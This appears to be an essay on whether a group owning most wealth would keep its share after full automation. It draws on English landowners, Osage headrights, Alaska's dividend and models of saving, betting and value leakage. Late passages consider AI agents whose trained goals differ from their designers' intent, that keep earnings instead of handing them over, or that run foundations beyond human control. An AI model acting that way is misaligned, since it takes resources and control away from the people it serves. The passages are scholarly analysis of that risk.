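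Income from English farmland began to fall in the late 1870s, when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies. The price of eight bushels of wheat fell from about 57 shillings in 1877 to less than 23 in 1894. Farm rents in England fell by roughly a quarter on average over the same period, and by much more in the wheat-growing counties of the south and east. Land also became a smaller part of a much larger economy. Piketty estimates in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that British farmland was worth about four years of national income around 1700 and is worth less than a tenth of one year's income today.

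The law was one reason more landowners didn't sell their farms and buy into the new economy while prices were high. Families commonly held their estates under "strict settlement", which made the current head of the family a tenant for life with limited power to sell. This was meant to stop a spendthrift heir from ruining the family, and it did, but it also kept the family's wealth in land. Parliament didn't give these life tenants a general power to sell until 1882, after prices had begun to fall.

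Another reason was that outsiders couldn't buy into much of the new economy. Many manufacturers ran family firms or partnerships and expanded out of their own profits, so they had little need for landowners' money. More landowners did enter business later. By 1896, 167 peers, more than a quarter of the total, were company directors, according to Thompson, though some companies wanted them mainly because their titles would impress investors.

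Landowners then lost political power, and taxes on their estates rose. They had dominated Parliament in 1800, but the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to most men. In 1894 the government introduced estate duty, a tax on estates at death, with a top rate of 8 percent. The House of Lords, where landowners still held a majority, rejected the budget of 1909, which raised taxes on land and high incomes. A 1911 law took away the Lords' power to block such measures. The top rate of estate duty reached 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. At 80 percent, a family that passes on an estate twice keeps 4 percent of it, unless it avoids the tax or rebuilds its wealth between deaths.

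Landowners sold a great deal of land after the First World War. Thompson suggested that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though John Beckett and Michael Turner have since argued that this is far too high. But land clearly did pass from landlords to farmers, since the share of farmland in England and Wales owned by the farmers who worked it rose from about 11 percent in 1914 to about 36 percent in 1927.

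The landowners' share and control had therefore fallen a long way by 1950. Many country houses were demolished or sold, but few of the families became poor by ordinary standards. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames through English estate records from 1858 to 2012 and found that 70 to 75 percent of a wealth advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passed from one generation to the next. At 72 percent, a family with 100 times the average wealth would still be expected to have five to six times the average three generations later. Their data cover rich families of all kinds, so this is only a rough guide to landowners. Guy Shrubsole, in *Who Owns England?* (2019), estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 percent of England.

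The claim that owners of the old capital lost the new economy is thus roughly right about their share, but it only partly explains their decline. Industrialists, merchants and bankers made new fortunes that landowners had no part in, and in Rubinstein's data merchants and bankers were more prominent among the very rich than manufacturers were. Foreign grain, and taxes backed by an electorate that landowners no longer controlled, also reduced the value of what they already had. Families with coal or city land did much better than families with wheat fields, which suggests that more varied holdings would have slowed the decline considerably, though they would not have spared landowners the taxes.

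### The Osage headrights

The Osage had clear legal title to an asset that boomed. A federal law of 1906 divided the surface of their reservation in Oklahoma among the 2,229 people on the tribal roll. It kept the oil and other minerals in common, with the United States as trustee. Each person on the roll received a "headright", an equal claim on the mineral income. The roll closed in 1907, so children born later could get a headright only by inheriting one.

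The scheme worked at first. In 1923 the Osage took in more than $30 million, according to David Grann's history *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017). That was about $13,500 per headright, roughly ten times what an average American worker earned in a year, and some families held several headrights.

Many owners could not spend this money freely. Federal law gave Oklahoma's county courts authority over the property of Osage whom officials judged "incompetent", a label that in practice depended largely on how much Osage ancestry a person had. The courts appointed guardians, most of them local white businessmen and lawyers, who decided what their wards could buy. A 1921 law limited restricted adults to $1,000 a quarter. A restricted adult with one headright in 1923 would have received $4,000 of the $13,500, and the rest would have stayed in an account that someone else managed.

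Guardians found many ways to take their wards' money. A guardian might buy a car for $250 and sell it to his ward for $1,250. Grann cites a government study's estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million directly from restricted accounts before 1925.

Some Osage were also murdered for their headrights. Non-Osage could inherit headrights, so an outsider could gain one by marrying an Osage and outliving her. William Hale, a powerful local rancher, had several relatives of his nephew's Osage wife killed so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to his family. The official count is about two dozen killings in the early 1920s, but Grann argues that the true number was much higher. Local doctors, lawmen and officials helped conceal some of the murders.

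Osage headrights are shares of the tribe's mineral income. In 1925 Congress barred outsiders from inheriting most headrights, but outsiders had already acquired many. Non-Osage people and institutions still hold about a quarter of them. In 2011 the United States agreed to pay the tribe $380 million to settle a claim that it had mismanaged the tribe's trust assets.

The Osage still legally owned their headrights, but judges, guardians and legislators from another group decided who was fit to manage money and which thefts to prosecute. Because the Osage did not control the high income their headrights brought, much of it went to others. An owner who relies on a trustee needs some way to dismiss a bad one, but Osage wards had to ask for this from the same courts that had appointed their guardians.

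### The Alaska dividend

Alaska's scheme is smaller and much less grim. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. In 1980 the state decided to pay part of the earnings to residents.

The original plan would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so a one-year resident would have received $50 and someone who had lived there since 1959 would have received $1,050. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

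In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down, by eight votes to one, Alaska's plan to pay larger dividends to people who had lived there longer. Alaska argued that the plan encouraged people to stay and to care about prudent management of the fund, and that it recognised past contributions. The court replied that the first two aims did not justify paying people for years they had lived there before the plan existed. It rejected the third aim outright, because a state that could rank citizens by length of residence could do the same for taxes or public services, and would end up with permanent classes of citizens.

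Alaska switched to equal payments and sent each eligible resident $1,000 that year. It can still require a year's residence, but it can't reserve the fund for the people who were there when the oil began to flow. By contrast, Kuwait's government can close the membership and expel people from it. Alaskans belong to a larger country whose courts protect newcomers, so existing members must accept that newcomers dilute their shares.

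Alaska's dividend was secure for more than thirty years. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters opposed letting the government use part of the fund's earnings for its budget. Then oil prices collapsed in 2014. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, and oil had paid for most of its public services. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022.

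A group of current and former legislators challenged the veto and lost. The Alaska Supreme Court held in 2017 that the constitution protects the principal of the fund but not the dividend, which the legislature must approve every year like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore full payments and make up for the cuts, but the legislature refused to fund either promise.

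The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought about three times as much. Meanwhile, the fund grew from about $53 billion in 2015 to more than $80 billion in 2025. The state now draws about 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or more than $5,000 per resident, and spends most of it on public services.

Alaskans still benefit from the income they no longer receive as payments, because without it they would have to pay more tax or accept fewer schools and roads. But a cut of $1,000 per person takes as much from a poor family of four as from a rich one, whereas an income tax would take more from the rich family. The payments shrank even though Alaskans kept their fund and their votes, because the constitution protected the fund's capital while only ordinary legislation protected the payments.

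### What these cases can't tell us

The workers in all four cases were human, which affected the outcomes. Foreigners outnumber Kuwait's citizens by more than two to one but have not taken over the country. The state can deport them, and their right to stay depends on a sponsor. Alsalem reports that since July 2025 they have also needed their employer's permission to leave Kuwait. Most came to earn money for their families rather than to govern. British workers did win political power, and the governments they helped elect taxed the landowners. Machines that obeyed their owners would not win power or elect governments that taxed those owners. Machines with aims of their own might be much harder to control than migrants who need a visa, particularly if the machines also ran the police and the army.

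Growth was slow as well. Britain's economy grew by about 2 percent a year in the nineteenth century, so it doubled roughly every 35 years. It doubled little more than twice between 1800 and 1880, when landowners lost their majority among the very rich. Landowners had decades to notice the change, lobby against it or marry into banking families. An economy that doubled every year would grow as much in less than two and a half years.

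A rival that began with a thousandth of the group's wealth and doubled it every year would overtake the group in ten years if the group's wealth stayed constant. No rival in these cases grew nearly that fast. Iraq was far stronger than Kuwait in 1990, but it did not grow stronger over the next seven months, and the coalition had time to assemble.

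## Would the members' wealth keep pace with their rivals'?

If all capital earns a return of r a year and an owner consumes a fraction c of their wealth each year, that wealth grows at r − c. The ratio between two owners' wealth therefore changes at a rate equal to the difference between their consumption fractions, whatever r is.

Suppose the group owns 90 percent of all wealth and consumes 3 percent of its wealth each year, while its rivals consume 1 percent of theirs. The group starts with nine times as much as its rivals, and this ratio shrinks by 2 percent a year. With continuous compounding, the two sides have equal wealth after ln(9)/0.02 years, or about 110, and the group owns only a tenth of all wealth after about 220.

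| Years | Group's share | Group's wealth if r is 5% (start = 1) | Group's wealth if r is 30% (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 55 | 75% | 3 | 2.8 million |
| 110 | 50% | 9 | 7.6 trillion |
| 165 | 25% | 27 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 220 | 10% | 81 | 6 × 10^25 |

The share falls on the same schedule at both rates of return. At 5 percent, the group is 81 times richer by the time it owns only a tenth of everything. At 30 percent, its wealth grows far faster, although physical limits would cut that growth short. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If energy use rose in step with wealth, after about 33 years the faster economy would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. After 110 years, it would need about 70 percent of the Sun's entire output.

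People might postpone the limit by learning to get more value from each unit of energy or by spreading into space. But Bostrom points out that even colonising the universe in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, which exponential growth eventually exceeds.

When growth slows, the return on wealth, r, has to fall, and the group's spending then threatens the size of its fortune as well as its share of the total. If r drops to 1 percent and the members keep consuming 3 percent of their wealth each year, that wealth shrinks by 2 percent a year and halves about every 35 years.

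### Do people spend more because they own more?

The 110-year figure holds only if the members raise their consumption in proportion to their wealth, and they might not. Suppose the group starts with 90 of 100 units of wealth and consumes a constant 2.7 units a year, while its rivals consume nothing. At a return of 30 percent, 9 units are enough to pay for that consumption for as long as the return lasts, and the other 81 can grow untouched. The group's share of total wealth settles at 81/91, or 89 percent. At a return of 5 percent, the group has to set aside 54 units, and its share settles at 78 percent.

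The group does much worse if each side reinvests a constant fraction of its income. If the group reinvests 60 percent and its rivals 80 percent, then at a return of 5 percent the rivals' wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, and the group's share of their combined wealth takes about 220 years to fall from 90 percent to half. At a return of 30 percent, the gap is six points and the same fall takes 37 years.

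So it matters a lot whether spending grows as fast as wealth when a fortune becomes enormous. The rich save a larger fraction of their income than the poor, and Trammell and Patel note that this holds all the way up the income scale, which suggests that spending lags behind wealth. But a payout rule like Alaska's can prevent this lag, because it fixes c at about 5 percent no matter how large the fund becomes. A billionaire who runs out of things to buy would keep pace with frugal rivals much better than a fund with such a rule.

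### Children and copies

Wealth per member grows at r − c − n, where r is the return on wealth, c is the share of wealth consumed each year, and n is the growth rate of the membership. Kuwait's citizen population grew by about 2.2 percent a year between 2010 and 2024. If a group grew that fast while earning a 5 percent return and consuming 3 percent, its wealth per member would fall slightly each year, even though its total wealth was growing. At a return of 30 percent, ordinary human birth rates would have little effect on the growth of wealth per member.

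Births also change how wealth is divided within the group, in a way that depends on the sharing rule. If families live on inherited capital, large families dilute their own fortunes. A fortune divided among four children in each of two generations ends up in sixteen pieces. If every newborn instead receives an equal share from the common stock, everyone's share shrinks, and a family line's fraction of the wealth equals its fraction of the membership.

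Differences in birth rates can greatly change a group's makeup over a few generations. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community whose women had nine children each on average. Suppose 1 percent of the members have families of that size, everyone else has two children per couple, and the children follow their parents' example. The large families multiply by 4.5 each generation, and after three generations they make up 48 percent of the group. Trammell and Patel accept that if policy succeeded in capping inequality, the future could belong to the people with the highest birth rates. Today, parents of many children can afford less education for each child, which lowers the children's wages. In an automated economy, having less education would no longer reduce the children's income much.

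An equal income does not keep members equal if returns are very high. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a basic income of $50,000 and a brief period in which investments multiply a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later. Anyone born after that period gets the same $50,000 but has missed the growth, so the widest gap might be between generations. The essay also argues that technology such as artificial wombs and robot nannies could let one person have thousands of children, and someone would then have to limit how many of them qualify for the income.

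The problem is most severe for uploads, the copyable minds that Bostrom considers. If one upload copied itself once a week, and every copy did the same, there would be 2^52 of them after a year, more than 500,000 for every human now alive. A state that had promised each one a minimum income would have gone bankrupt long before then.

Faster economic growth isn't enough to keep the promise, because anyone who wants more copies can make them as quickly as new computers appear. The number of claimants then grows as fast as the resources to support them. Bostrom concludes that without social limits on reproduction, average income would fall until people could no longer afford to reproduce often. A group that admits uploads therefore needs a limit on copying, or a rule that copies split the original's income. Under the second rule, whoever decides to make a copy bears the cost. Moravec's plan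 avoids the problem by excluding anyone who moves into a machine body.

### Do the most patient end up owning everything?

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, studied unequal saving by imagining families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. A family with a discount rate of 3 percent values satisfaction a year from now about 3 percent less than the same satisfaction today. It saves when the interest rate is above 3 percent and runs down its wealth when the rate is lower.

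Ramsey held the amount of labour constant, so additional capital lowers the interest rate. He also assumed that a family needs a minimum income to stay alive and that at some finite income, which he called "bliss", it has everything it could want. Society settles only when no family is still changing its spending. By then, every family that discounts the future at less than the interest rate must have reached bliss, and every family that discounts it at more must be down to the minimum, an outcome Ramsey described as "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

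Suppose a country has 100 families, and bliss costs each family 10 units a year and subsistence 1. The country's income then determines how many families are in each class. If it settles at 280 units, 20 families live in bliss on 200 units and the other 80 live at subsistence on the remaining 80. Ramsey thought that reaching such an equilibrium might take centuries.

This became known as Ramsey's conjecture, and Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a starker version of it. His households also live for ever and have fixed degrees of impatience, but no income ever satisfies them completely. They earn wages and cannot borrow against future ones. If three households have impatience rates of 2, 3 and 4 percent, the most patient one keeps saving until the return on capital falls to 2 percent. The other two find that return too low to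 be worth waiting for, so they consume their capital until none is left and then live on their wages.

Full automation would change both halves of this result. There might be little or no wage to fall back on, but the return need not fall as capital accumulates, because new machines would no longer need workers to run them. If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, an owner without wages consumes a fraction of wealth equal to their impatience. People with an impatience of 3 percent then behave exactly like the group in the table. Their share tends to zero, as in Becker's model, but their wealth keeps growing as long as the return stays above 3 percent.

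This result depends heavily on the assumption that families live forever, which requires each generation to care about its descendants as it cares about its own future. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start their working lives without capital and spend all their savings before they die. Then even fairly impatient people own some capital in middle age, and no class ends up owning all of it.

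But those people build their savings from wages. Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated economy, young people who inherited nothing would have no way to start saving. They also cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Human families therefore only roughly match the families in Ramsey's model. A foundation, a company or an AI system with stable goals and no expected date of death would fit the model better, which is a reason to expect the group's rivals to be more patient than its members.

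Members will also differ in how much they consume, which could stop the group's share from shrinking to nothing but leave most members with very little of it. In the example where the group has 90 units and its rivals have 10, suppose that a tenth of the members own 9 units and consume 1 percent of their wealth a year, as the rivals do. The rest own 81 units and consume 3 percent. After 110 years, the frugal tenth owns half of the group's wealth. In the long run, the frugal members' descendants and the rivals own nearly everything, in the original ratio of 9 to 10, so the group's share settles at 47 percent. If the group had instead owned its capital in common and voted to consume 3 percent, its members would have stayed equal, but its share would have kept falling.

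### Better forecasts and bolder bets

Investors also gain wealth relative to others by predicting better. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examined whether markets shift wealth towards people with more accurate beliefs. They found that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event at every future date, patience and beliefs alone determine which investors survive. The consumption of the others tends to zero.

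Their companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), gives each investor a score for the case where beliefs are fixed and the same odds apply every year. The score is the logarithm of the investor's discount factor, which measures patience, minus the distance between the investor's beliefs and the true odds. The paper measures this distance by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio of true to believed probability. Any investor whose score is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

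Mistaken beliefs can shrink a group's share of wealth surprisingly fast. Suppose that each year is equally likely to be good or bad, and that people can bet on which it will be. Someone who believes that the chance of a good year is 60 percent loses about 0.02 from their score, as much as if they consumed two percentage points more of their wealth each year. Someone who believes it is 70 percent loses almost 0.09. If the group believed 70 percent and its equally patient rivals knew the true odds, the group's share of all wealth would fall from 90 percent to half in about 25 years.

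Members wouldn't have to forecast as well as an AI system to avoid losing their share of wealth through betting. In Blume and Easley's simplest case, prices equal the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. An investor who accepts the market's odds and buys a proportional slice of everything, as an index fund does, neither gains nor loses share through betting. This protects uninformed owners as long as they can buy a slice of everything.

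The theorem also assumes that total output has an upper bound, and Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if output grows too quickly. An owner's attitude to uneven consumption makes no difference to survival in a stagnant economy, but it could decide who owns most of the wealth in a fast-growing one. For example, two owners might be equally well informed and have the same impatience of 1 percent, but one gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of consumption, while the other dislikes uneven consumption more and lets wealth grow only half as fast. At a return of 5 percent, their wealth would grow by 4 and 2 percent a year. At a return of 30 percent, it would grow by 29 and 14.5 percent, and if the second owner started with a 90 percent share, it would fall to half in 15 years.

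The result also fails when markets are incomplete, as Blume and Easley themselves show. Massari's (2013) *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* gives a counterexample to one of their theorems, which was supposed to give a sufficient condition for an investor to vanish when people differ in patience and learn from experience. The counterexample concerns investors who learn, so it doesn't undermine the simpler score for people with fixed beliefs.

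How much risk to take is a separate choice. The best-known guide is the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly stake part of their wealth on a bet that has a 60 percent chance of winning and pays a profit equal to the stake. Under the Kelly rule, they stake 20 percent of their current wealth each time. After 60 wins and 40 losses, they have about 7.5 times their original wealth. An investor who staked 10 percent each time has 4.5 times their original wealth, one who staked 40 percent has lost a fifth of it, and one who staked everything went bankrupt at the first loss.

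Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé show that, among investors who divide their money between assets in fixed proportions, only those who follow a rule closely related to this one are guaranteed to keep a positive share of the market in the long run, whatever the initial distribution of wealth. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a related result that also covers incomplete markets: once Kelly investors dominate and prices reflect their choices, no other strategy can grow wealth faster at those prices.

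Excessive caution is a modest handicap for the group. In the example, the wealth of the investor who stakes 10 percent grows about half a percentage point less per bet than that of the one who stakes 20 percent. It would take more than 400 bets for the cautious investor's share of their joint wealth to fall from 90 percent to half. Trying to catch up is far more dangerous. Trammell and Patel say that people outside the very richest would have to invest unusually boldly to gain a significant share, and that most who try will probably go bust. Such boldness doesn't suit someone who mainly wants a secure income.

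### Who would inherit the most?

Trammell and Patel combine these results in a forecast published in December 2025. They predict that full automation would leave income inequality very high but steady if everyone faced the same taxes, escaped major losses, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

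They don't expect saving and returns to be equal, however, so they think inequality would keep growing from there. In the absence of redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest in a Kelly-like way and can commit themselves and their heirs to carrying on. A single extravagant generation would be enough to drop a family from the list. Someone who spends nine tenths of a fortune and then saves two points more than everyone else needs about 115 years to regain the same relative position, and there are no high wages to speed this up. (Binding trusts might prevent such lapses.)

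Even a fairly small difference in returns would have a large effect. In the basic formula, earning one percentage point less has exactly the same effect as consuming one point more. If the general return is 30 percent, an investor who earns nine tenths of that falls behind by three points a year, which is enough to reduce a 90 percent share to 50 percent in 73 years.

Trammell and Patel give two main reasons why small investors might earn lower returns than large ones. Good advice and research have fixed costs, which take up a smaller share of a large fortune. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010, American universities that started with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them. Small investors also cannot buy into most private companies, and new firms often grow fastest while they are private. The private share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to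 19 percent by the time of Trammell and Patel's essay. Many economists attribute the rise to the growing importance of technology and other intangible assets. Outside investors struggle to value these assets, and a company may have to reveal them to attract such investors.

If private companies make up 19 percent of corporate capital and earn ten percentage points more than public ones, an investor restricted to public companies earns 1.9 points less than someone who owns a proportional share of all companies. That is almost the same as the two-point difference in the table, and even a perfectly disciplined investor would face it. The ten-point figure is an assumption, and private companies also fail more often, so the true gap could be much smaller.

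Stock-market listings of AI companies would narrow the gap but not close it. Once a company is listed, index funds can hold it, and their investors then earn the same return on it as anyone else. But they buy at the current price, after the early growth has gone to founders, employees and private backers. Amazon was worth less than $0.5 billion when it listed in 1997, so the public could share in almost all of its later growth. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, while it was still private. Someone who buys at a listing on that scale can keep pace with the earlier owners from then on, but misses the gains they have already made. A wave of listings would therefore show that small investors aren't permanently shut out of AI, but not that they had received an equal return.

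Public companies provide some indirect access to private ones. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. That was less than 4 percent of Microsoft's value, so an ordinary shareholder had only slight exposure to OpenAI. Trammell and Patel also doubt that listings would remain common in a very unequal world. Companies accept the costs of listing to reach more investors, and they would gain little from it if a few people held nearly all the money.

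A group that invests together could benefit from these economies of scale. With 90 percent of all wealth, it would be the largest investor in the world, and private companies would have strong reason to deal with it. Trammell and Patel note that an American with a retirement account can't invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but the sultan of Oman can. In a passage added in January 2026, they reason that if large investors earn more, small ones would gain by giving them their capital for a proportional share of the profits. Only the costs of such deals and the difficulty of trusting the other party would stop them. If the same 90 percent were divided into a billion private accounts, it could earn less each year than it would in one fund.

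### What if accumulation stops?

Albrecht disputes an earlier step in the forecast, arguing that returns may fall too low for accumulation to continue. For simplicity, he measures inequality by the division between workers and owners, an assumption he says he would like to drop. His reply therefore doesn't contradict the claim that some owners' wealth would grow faster than others'.

If Albrecht is right about returns, impatient owners could end up worse off than Trammell and Patel predict. His basic model gives all savers the same impatience, somewhere between 3 and 5 percent. If savers differ in impatience, Becker's result applies again. The most patient owners keep investing until the return is only just high enough to satisfy them, and everyone else then spends down their own capital. If accumulation stops, a group that spends too much can therefore lose wealth in absolute terms, whereas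 with endless accumulation it would grow richer even as its share shrank.

Members who had spent their capital might still find paid work, since workers would receive 20 or 30 percent of income in Albrecht's scenario, though a group of pensioners and rentiers might not. Albrecht also mentions that the rich could become more patient as their wealth grows and accept lower returns, which would help a group that starts with 90 percent of everything, at least until its rivals became just as rich. He argues that taxing capital during the transition would discourage saving and lower wages, so using such a tax to hold back the group's rivals could hurt members who still work.

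## Would new wealth go to the machines and founders that create it?

A founder with a good idea but little wealth can end up owning much of a valuable company, even if someone else paid for its first machines. If AI systems could found companies and keep the proceeds, humans might lose most of their share of the world's wealth without theft, war or any seizure of property. This could happen even if humans owned all the capital at the start and saved as much as the AI systems did.

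The argument rests on value leakage, the part of newly created wealth that goes to agents other than the existing owners. Its proponents describe several ways wealth could leak and add that even a tiny leak would be ruinous in a fast-growing economy. The leaks are plausible, but the arithmetic is more favorable to the owners than this claim implies.

### How people who own everything could miss the gains

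The most valuable capital of an automated economy may not exist yet. British landowners had this problem when their fields became a small part of a much larger economy. The owners of today's office blocks, oilfields and car factories would have to shift their wealth into AI models, computing power and assets that nobody has thought of yet. Selling old assets takes time, and by the time owners can clearly see what to buy, the price has usually gone up.

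An owner who can't pick winners can't buy a share of every company either. Funds can't buy into most private companies, where much of the early growth happens, and some of the best new firms hardly need investors. Suppose a founder borrows $100,000 at 10 percent interest, repays it after ten years, and by then owns a company worth $1 billion. The lender has received about $259,000, or 0.03 percent of the company's value. A fund that holds only established companies may also lose money on them, because the newcomers take their customers.

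If humans owned everything, newcomers would have to buy or rent chips and electricity from them. The owners could try to capture the new wealth through the price they charge. Suppose they control all the computing power, which costs them nothing extra to supply, and three AI-run businesses could earn $100, $60 and $30 from an hour of it. The single price that earns the owners the most is $60. Two businesses pay it, so the owners collect $120, and the business that could earn $100 keeps $40.

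To collect the full $190, the owners would have to charge each business exactly what the hour is worth to it and stop businesses from reselling hours to one another. Landlords before industrialisation could come close, because they knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take most of the surplus. They were much worse at judging the same field's value as the site of a cotton mill. Competition between owners further reduces what they collect by pushing the price down towards the cost of supply.

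Managers can also take wealth from shareholders. An investor with $100,000 spread evenly over 1,000 companies has $100 in each. If the managers of one company quietly divert 1 percent of its value to themselves, the investor loses $1, which is too little to justify an hour's investigation. AI managers might work too fast for any shareholder to follow and deal mostly with other AI managers, which would make such diversions harder to notice.

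### How much damage would a small leak do?

Suppose 1 percent of all capital passes to newcomers in each round of growth. The original owners' share falls to 99 percent after one round, about 98 percent after two, half after 69, and a tenth after 229. By this calculation, even a small transfer in each round seems enough to eventually take nearly everything from the original owners.

Newcomers might take 1 percent of each year's gains and none of the existing wealth. If total wealth grows by 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, the original owners' wealth grows by 29.7 percent a year. Their share of the total halves in ln(2)/0.003 ≈ 230 years.

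| What newcomers take each year | Years for the owners' share to halve at 5% growth | Years at 30% growth | Growth in total wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all capital | 69 | 69 | 32-fold at 5%, a billion-fold at 30% |
| 1% of the gains | 1,390 | 230 | 10^30-fold |
| 10% of the gains | 139 | 23 | 1,000-fold |
| 50% of the gains | 28 | 4.6 | 4-fold |

When the leak to machines and founders is a fixed fraction of the gains on the human minority's wealth, faster growth makes the minority's share halve sooner but doesn't change how much the economy must grow first. With a 1 percent leak, total wealth has to double a hundred times. Physical limits would almost certainly stop growth long before that, so a leak this small would probably never matter.

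If newcomers own 1 percent of new machines, that is dangerous to existing owners only if it takes 1 percent of the whole stock each year, which would require new machines to make all the old ones worthless every year. Real machines don't go out of date that fast. In Albrecht's example, AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year. If the economy also grows by 30 percent a year, the machines built each year amount to 60 percent of the existing stock. If newcomers own 1 percent of those, the existing owners' share halves in about 115 years.

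The argument is stronger if the leak is large, which is plausible. Founders and early employees often own a big part of a new company, so 1 percent may be far too low for the fastest-growing industries. If half of all gains went to newcomers, the original owners' share would halve in under five years at 30 percent growth, even though their wealth would double over the same period.

All of these figures assume that the newcomers are outside the group and that none of their wealth flows back to it. If the group is a class of shareholders or the citizens of one country, any outside founder's fortune counts as a leak. If the group is all of humanity, a human founder's fortune isn't a leak, even if it increases inequality among humans.

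A flow in the other direction would also stop the decline, for example if members founded successful companies of their own or taxed new fortunes. Suppose everyone earns the same return and saves at the same rate, and each year outsiders take 1 percent of the members' capital while members take 0.25 percent of the outsiders'. The members' share then falls a long way but settles at 20 percent.

### Could the newcomers work for the members?

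An obvious reply is that if AI systems are better than people at spotting new businesses, people can have AI systems spot them on their behalf. In the computing cartel example, the business that keeps $40 would pass it on to its human owners. Landowners in 1800 would have done far better if their share of the nation's capital had come with the same share of its engineers and industrialists, all working only to enrich them.

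AI systems that worked for themselves might also struggle to earn much. If anyone can run another copy of an AI system for $1 an hour, customers won't pay much more than $1 for an hour of its work, so it can save almost nothing. Human workers did better during industrialisation partly because nobody could copy them. To earn more, an independent AI system would need to sell something scarce, such as an idea its competitors didn't have, or start work while skilled labour was still expensive.

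The reply requires only that the system obey by handing over the money, but even this isn't guaranteed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare giving an AI agent a goal to writing a contract, which can never cover every case. Someone who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million hasn't said how much it may spend on its own computing, or who should get a business opportunity it finds. Training may also have given the agent a different goal from the one its designers intended. And if supervision lowers the members' returns, independent systems will grow faster than obedient ones.

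Even if engineers solve these problems and every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, humans could still lose their share, because some owners will want things that pay no human. A rich philanthropist might set up a foundation to advance science, put AI systems in charge of it, and tell them to keep all its patents and reinvest all its income. The philanthropist might exclude humans from its management, believing they would be less faithful to the mission. The foundation's wealth would then support no human and be outside human control, and if the philanthropist later had second thoughts, it may be too late to change anything.

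Gifts to such foundations support the argument better than founders do, because they come out of members' whole stock of wealth and not only the gains. If members gave the foundations 1 percent of their wealth every year, and otherwise saved at the same rate as the foundations, their share would halve in 69 years whatever the rate of growth. In practice the foundations would probably save more, because they would spend nothing on human consumption.

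Nobody knows how many people would do this. Most people with money to leave have relatives or causes that involve humans, and a foundation that cures diseases or publishes its discoveries would make members better off in absolute terms even as it reduced their share. But the gifts are permanent, so a few unusual donors in each generation could have a large effect over several centuries.

### Can an AI system own anything?

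An AI system can lawfully build up its own wealth only if it can own property or control something that does, such as a company. The law treats companies as "juristic" persons because doing so is useful, whereas humans are natural persons. People usually credit this idea to Pope Innocent IV, who used it in 1250 to describe how monasteries could have rights despite having no soul (Hoel and Aguirre, *The Rights Monster*, 2026).

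American law doesn't recognise AI systems as persons, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. The laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose, but they prevent judges from granting personhood through case law. A bill that a Missouri Senate committee heard in March 2026 would specifically bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's manager or director, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

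The four state laws don't settle whether an AI system may run a company that is itself a legal person, and company law settles it only partly. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. The Delaware Code requires a limited liability company, a more flexible form, to have at least one owner, called a member. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, said in January 2026 that an AI agent probably couldn't start a limited liability company because the process includes various "human touches", according to Government Technology.

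Some other states have looser rules. *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) points out that a limited liability company can exist there without any members, for example after they have all died. An AI system could in principle run such a company, and one permissive state might be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. This legal form is the most worrying for the members' share, since a company without owners has nobody to pay dividends to.

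Delaware is considering a new type of company designed to be managed by AI. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" in which an AI agent would run daily business and could buy and sell property in the company's name. The company would have a single member, who must keep it adequately funded but would otherwise be mostly shielded from its debts. A committee of officials and outside experts would decide who may take part in a 30-month trial, and officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it.

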